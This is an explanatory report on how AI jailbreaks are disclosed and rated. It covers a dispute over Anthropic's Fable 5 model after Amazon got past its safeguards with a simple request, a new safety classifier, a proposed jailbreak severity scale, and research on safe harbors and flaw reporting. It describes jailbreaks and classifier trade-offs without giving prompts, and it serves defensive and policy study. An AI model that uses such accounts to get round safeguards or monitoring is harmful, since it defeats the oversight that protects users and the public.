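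In its defense, Anthropic repeated what it had said when it launched Fable, that it suspected no developer could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It aimed to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find, and to monitor use so that it could shut down successful attacks. It had begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to support this monitoring. Anthropic said that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry, though it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

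The government's case is harder to reconstruct because its letter gave so little detail. The signers of the open letter understood the government's justification to be that Fable gives users abilities beyond those of other models. There is a reasonable argument for this view, since Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos, and only its safeguards keep the public from abilities that Anthropic had chosen to restrict. Amazon had got past some of those safeguards with a very simple request. When a company responds to such a report by explaining that no model is perfectly secure, an official may well take this as a refusal to fix a known flaw.

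Politics makes it harder to judge how much this argument counted. The source who spoke to Axios said the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, pointed to the administration's open hostility toward Anthropic and asked whether objective security concerns were driving the order.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. These results are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers little they lacked, but weaker evidence about the technique, because Amazon had used known and planted vulnerabilities. The tests do not show whether the same request could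 lead Fable to vulnerabilities that the other models would miss, although Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government on a new safety classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government let some US organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic reports that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

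Within three weeks, Anthropic had blocked a behavior that Moussouris thought nobody could meaningfully fix. It patched the exploit but left the model with the ability that she had said could not be removed without harm. Anthropic acknowledged a drawback she had also predicted, that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it did not say how much more often. Moussouris titled her follow-up of 2 July "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

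Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This creates what it calls a safety margin, so that a dangerous request is still blocked if the classifier's assessment is slightly off. Anthropic considers Amazon's technique a minor jailbreak that got through only requests within this margin. Preventing such jailbreaks means blocking more requests like these, most of which come from people fixing their own code.

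Even a small increase in false alarms can interrupt many legitimate users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable gets a million debugging requests a day and 100 of them come from attackers using this technique. A classifier that catches 99 of those 100 but flags an extra 1 percent of legitimate requests will interrupt about 10,000 people, or roughly 100 for each attacker it stops. That may be worth it if each attack could do great damage, but it is hard to justify if the attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

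Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. This makes blocking less harmful to legitimate users, who still get an answer. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so the classifier helps mostly with harder vulnerabilities that Opus would miss.

FAR.AI later measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on 29 July, reported that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks, whereas less than $300 was enough to break either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The date suggests that FAR.AI tested Fable with the new classifier, so the result may not apply to the version that the government objected to. Withstanding one test also doesn't guarantee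 that a model is secure, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The episode also changed who hears about jailbreaks. Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant ones and to share the safeguards it builds in response. It opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, for jailbreaks that get Fable to help with cyberattacks. The program doesn't pay for reports, but anyone can submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish once they agree on timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic's program for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons jailbreaks has much stricter secrecy rules, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk.

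### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. For software, that measure is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. The Zero Day Initiative gave its ChatGPT finding a 6.5, based on a high loss of confidentiality and no damage to the system's integrity or availability. Those categories suit a stolen database better than a chatbot that answers a question it should refuse.

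After Fable's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scorer rates a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
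- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The four scores add up to a provisional level, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. It may do so, for example, when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch, so a flaw can be rated more severe because it is slow to fix. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how easy or well known it is.

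Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software. In December 2021, when the vulnerability became public, a jailbreak that led a model to find it would have scored high on capability gain, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

### Scoring a hypothetical jailbreak

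Suppose a researcher spends three months finding a way to make a coding model uncover serious vulnerabilities in server software that no other available tool can find. The technique works on many programs, but it takes skilled prompting and dozens of attempts, and an expert has to weed out some false alarms. The researcher reports it privately. The table shows how the technique's ratings might change over time.

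| Axis | Reported privately | After a leak | Once free models can do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High, but below the maximum because of the false alarms | Unchanged | 0 |
| Breadth | High | Unchanged | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | Low | Unchanged | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | Maximum | Not scored |

A jailbreak's scores might add up to CJS-2, or medium, at the time of the report. If the technique relies on the model's general skill at reading code, a quick mitigation is unlikely, and Anthropic could raise the level to CJS-3. A leak would then add the full value of the discoverability axis to the total, even though the model had not changed. This gives the developer a reason to ask for secrecy while it works on a mitigation. Once free models are equally capable, the jailbreak drops to CJS-0 even if no one has fixed it.

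Such a drop means only that this jailbreak no longer adds much to the danger. The vulnerabilities in the server software may be easier to find than ever. If each developer compares its model with everyone else's, every new release can also lower the scores of jailbreaks on the other models, even as attackers become more capable overall.

Amazon's finding would probably score very high on discoverability, since almost anyone might ask a model to fix code. But if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the finding's capability gain is zero or close to it. At zero, the other three ratings would not count, and the dispute between Anthropic and the government would depend only on how capability gain is measured.

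### What a score can decide

When no patch exists, a severity score can still help people decide how urgently to respond, whom to tell and how closely to guard the details. Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It also says it is setting up a team to watch key reporting channels around the clock. A government could reserve recalls, which cut off every user, for the highest severity levels.

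The scale does not measure how much a mitigation disrupts users. Two jailbreaks rated CJS-2 could deserve different responses if a developer can block one with almost no effect on users but can block the other only by interrupting thousands of programmers. The developer still has to weigh that disruption separately, as Anthropic did with its new classifier.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks, modeled on CVSS. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's axes. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* suggests that AI developers could learn from two decades of scoring software vulnerabilities.

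A shared scale would make it easier to compare jailbreaks across developers, but there would still be the question of who does the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcomed Anthropic's draft but warned that developers have an incentive to understate severity because successful jailbreaks hurt their reputation. If Anthropic had given Amazon's finding a CJS-0 on 12 June, officials who already distrusted its choice of reviewer would have had little reason to accept the score.

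## What would safe harbors and flaw reports change?

People who find jailbreaks usually have to break a company's terms of service to do it. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the rules of seven AI companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The terms for popular systems banned jailbreaking and other ways around safeguards, and the companies did not clearly say when research was exempt. They could close an account without giving a reason, or sue. Longpre and his colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator plagiarized existing images.

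Some researchers responded cautiously by studying milder attacks than they could have, publishing late, or telling only close contacts what they had found. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, who wanted the rules changed. But they had also gone ahead with the research, so the paper may understate how many others the rules scared off.

### Two promises

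The paper proposes that companies offer a two-part safe harbor. The legal part is a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the company's disclosure policy. The company would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and would waive any terms of service that forbid it. This promise could not protect anyone from criminal prosecution, which is up to governments.

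The extent of the legal risk is unclear. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a 2022 expert workshop, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) noted that many attacks on models may fall outside the anti-hacking law because the attacker never gains unauthorized access to a computer. But another part of the law forbids damaging a system and defines damage broadly. Losing an account is a more common risk, and a promise not to sue doesn't prevent it.

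The technical part of the safe harbor is therefore a promise not to penalize accounts for good-faith research. A company can't tell from a prompt whether the person typing it is a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to identify researchers. A university or nonprofit could vouch for them in advance and give them access through its own keys, and the institution would then be answerable for any misuse. Otherwise, a researcher whose account the company suspends could appeal to get it back, ideally to independent reviewers.

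Researchers would also have to test only the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users and promptly report what they find. Anyone who came across personal data would have to stop testing, report it and delete their copies. Researchers would keep details of the flaws confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would be illegal.

The 90-day deadline comes from software, but a deadline also has an advantage for flaws that cannot be fixed. If a policy required silence until the company had fixed the flaw, the company could keep an unfixable one secret forever, and a researcher who published it would lose all protection.

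In early 2024 Meta and Anthropic already offered safe harbors for security research, but each reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and his co-authors considered this the most important thing to change. A company embarrassed by a finding could decide afterward that the researcher had acted in bad faith, so researchers can't know in advance whether they will be protected. The conflict of interest is worse when a flaw can't be patched, because the company can't end the embarrassment by releasing a fix. Under their proposal, researchers would have to be able to justify their conduct in court.

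### Reports that companies decline

A safe harbor is of limited use if the company doesn't want the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36 percent had no way to report a vulnerability. Among the policies that mentioned each type of flaw, 9 of 10 accepted reports of model extraction (the theft of a model through its public interface), 10 of 14 accepted prompt injection, and only 3 of 11 accepted jailbreaks.

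Google excluded jailbreaks partly because fully mitigating them "may be completely infeasible". OpenAI excluded some issues because they "cannot be fixed directly". Only two vendors gave this kind of reason, while more said that the behavior was expected or had no demonstrable security impact. Still, other people have more need to hear about a flaw if nobody can fix it, and a company that declines a report for that reason has misunderstood what the report is for. Some companies do accept such reports through other channels, such as Google's separate channel for abuse risks.

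*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for flaw reports, disclosure programs that cover more than security bugs, and a shared route by which one report could reach everyone affected. Participants in the 2022 workshop had already described the lack of such a route. Musser and colleagues found that companies rarely told competitors, suppliers or users about attacks on their models, that many security teams lacked the expertise to notice an attack, and that there was no trusted forum for sharing the information.

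### One jailbreak, five models

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on four companies' chatbots and on a fifth developer's open-weight model. With these proposals in place, the disclosure might go as follows.

| Step | What happens | Value if no patch exists |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The researcher tries the jailbreak on all five models under a safe harbor | Shows how widely it works, without costing the researcher any accounts |
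| Report | One form records the model versions, how to reproduce the attack, the likely harm and the planned publication date | Lets each developer confirm the attack and watch for it |
| Routing | All five developers and CERT/CC receive the report on the same day | Gives everyone equal time to prepare mitigations |
| Repair | Each developer tries to remove the weakness | None, though a developer may still block this exploit |
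| Waiting | Everyone keeps the details confidential for the agreed period | Some, while developers are still adding mitigations |
| Publication | The researcher describes the jailbreak, perhaps without the prompts | Warns the public and helps others test their defenses |

Repair is the only part of the disclosure process that requires a patch, though the wait before publication loses much of its purpose without one. Routing flaw reports to all the affected companies may be the biggest improvement on current practice. CERT/CC's warnings about the Inception jailbreak, for instance, went out to the companies weeks apart.

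Sending a report to more people also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient had a hypothetical 2 percent chance of leaking the jailbreak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6 percent with three recipients and 33 percent with twenty. A leaked jailbreak may stay useful for years, especially against the open-weight model, whereas a leaked software bug stops being dangerous once everyone has installed the patch.

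### FLARE-AI

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a version of the form and the shared route. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had 7 to 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the team found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

Their form first has reporters state whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw. It also includes a question about child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess, and directs those reports to specialist authorities. The answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are always required, and a thorough reporter can fill in up to 30.

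The result is a structured file that other organizations' software can read. The system doesn't store it by default. Reporters can download the file and send it themselves, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, government agencies and databases. To reduce the risk of leaks, developers receive the full technical details, while public incident databases receive only what is fit to publish. The file also records when the reporter plans to publish, which may be the only deadline for a flaw that has no fix. Only two of the 12 existing systems collected this date.

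Tests so far have been small. In the summer of 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, and security researchers among them used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. They had trouble with confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, which the team fixed. The team left it to future research to test whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or quicker responses. For now, there is evidence that people can use the form, but no evidence that developers will act on the reports it sends them.

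### An identifier or an independent panel

The CVE system is a shared way to track flaws in ordinary software, giving each publicly known vulnerability its own identifier. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if machine learning flaws got identifiers too. Their test case was CERT/CC's notice about classifiers trained by gradient descent.

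Under a literal reading of the CVE rules, the flaw seemed to qualify for one identifier covering the whole training method, since nobody knew a secure way to use it. But the entry would stay open for an unknown length of time. When US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" usually means those with a CVE identifier, so agencies would have to fix a flaw that nobody knows how to fix. Some CERT/CC analysts preferred to list it as a general category of weakness, which agencies would not be required to patch. Spring and his co-authors made no final recommendation.

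They also considered giving identifiers to individual trained models, which would allow more practical advice. For example, researchers had designed a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two popular systems for detecting people. Someone running one of those systems could require uniforms or switch to infrared cameras without patching the model. But researchers might stop sharing models if an identifier seemed to discredit their work.

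In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) define a flaw more narrowly than most, as unexpected behavior outside the intent and scope that the developer states in a model card, a public description of the model. In their process, a reporter submits examples, and the developer accepts or rejects them. The reporter can appeal a rejection to an independent panel, which can look at confidential data that the developer wouldn't show the reporter.

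A developer may use its card to exclude known problems that it does not intend to resolve, or cannot resolve, within a year. If it excluded prompt injection, nobody could get a report of it officially recognized. Customers would at least have a written warning from the company with the most reason to keep quiet about the problem. The danger is that a card could be so vague, or exclude so much, that almost no report would qualify. To limit this, the proposal brings common uses into scope even if the developer never planned for them, and it lets the panel call for public disclosure of a serious problem that is out of scope.

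Cattell and colleagues also propose retesting the flaws described in accepted reports on later versions of a model. Retesting doesn't require a patch, and it would catch a jailbreak that still works after a company has marked it "resolved", as one researcher says happened with Claude.

In a trial at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, participants received model cards and prepared statistically valid reports, and an independent panel settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues say the trial showed that the approach is feasible. However, a developer that takes part in an organized event is likely to be more cooperative than one that receives an unwelcome report without warning.

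### Misuse, floods and liability

A malicious user could claim to be a researcher. Under the 2024 proposal, a safe harbor would protect conduct, which others can examine afterward, so anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would not be protected. That works well enough for the promise not to sue. It is less convincing for the promise not to suspend accounts, because suspension is a mitigation against attackers who keep trying, and a lawsuit months later can't take back weapon instructions they have already obtained. Allowing appeals after a suspension keeps this mitigation in place but interrupts real researchers. Having a university vouch for researchers in advance avoids the interruption, but it depends on how carefully the university checks them.

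Companies may also fear a flood of trivial reports. Security researchers told the FLARE-AI team that reports differing only by small changes to a prompt could swamp the system, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning. Cattell and his co-authors point out that every model makes mistakes, so a spam filter's maker learns very little from a single email that slips past it, but an easy and repeatable way past the filter is worth reporting. Without a patch, the duplicates may never stop, but they are useful evidence of how widely a flaw is known. If 15 strangers report the same jailbreak in one month, keeping it confidential for two more months protects hardly anyone.

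The fear of liability is harder to answer. A written report proves that a company knew about a flaw, which may look bad in court if the company can't fix it. Musser and colleagues thought the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, might one day act against companies that deploy vulnerable AI systems. But they thought it was most likely to do so over weaknesses common to all machine learning models, which companies can reasonably anticipate. If so, refusing reports would be a poor defense, since the company should have known anyway. A company that advertises a model as robust despite foreseeable flaws might also face a charge of deception. Hardly any cybersecurity cases had produced a ruling on the merits by 2023, so lawyers could still reasonably advise a company to put as little as possible in writing.

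### Adoption by late 2026

OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, though the limits of that phrase were unclear. By August 2025, Piao and colleagues found safe harbor clauses in 67 percent of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI vulnerabilities and 18 percent of those that didn't. Most of the policies that mentioned jailbreaks excluded them, so a safe harbor clause may not protect someone who finds a jailbreak. Anthropic's 2026 program for cyber jailbreaks is an exception. Transluce's policy on advance notice gives developers another reason to offer a safe harbor.

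Governments have done less. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) complained that Congress encouraged protections for security research but not for AI safety research. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI researchers from the ban on circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works. It concluded that many of the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control of their own platforms. The exemption would not have removed those obstacles, because copyright rules cannot stop a company from closing an account.

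In January 2026 the bug bounty platform HackerOne (2026) announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies can adopt to authorize AI testing and protect the testers. CyberScoop reported that it extends to AI safety and unintended behavior, and that it builds on the Justice Department's 2022 decision not to prosecute good-faith security research and on an earlier HackerOne safe harbor. In the earlier version, HackerOne tells companies and researchers who disagree about good faith to look to common best practices. This is fairer than letting the company decide, but the two sides could still disagree about what those practices require.

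Evaluators who work with a company's permission have gained more. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard (2025) sets minimum operating conditions for independent outside evaluations. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now had access much like its own employees'. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions to their reports but cannot block them. Its other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish. The next month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently on agreed subjects, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

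Redaction can work well for a flaw that nobody can fix, if it removes the method and leaves the finding. Delay is more worrying, because without a patch to wait for, the company has no obvious point at which it should stop asking for more time. The companies also chose these evaluators. The 2024 proposal warned that access programs tend to favor people with connections, and someone outside those programs who finds a jailbreak still depends on the company's public policy.
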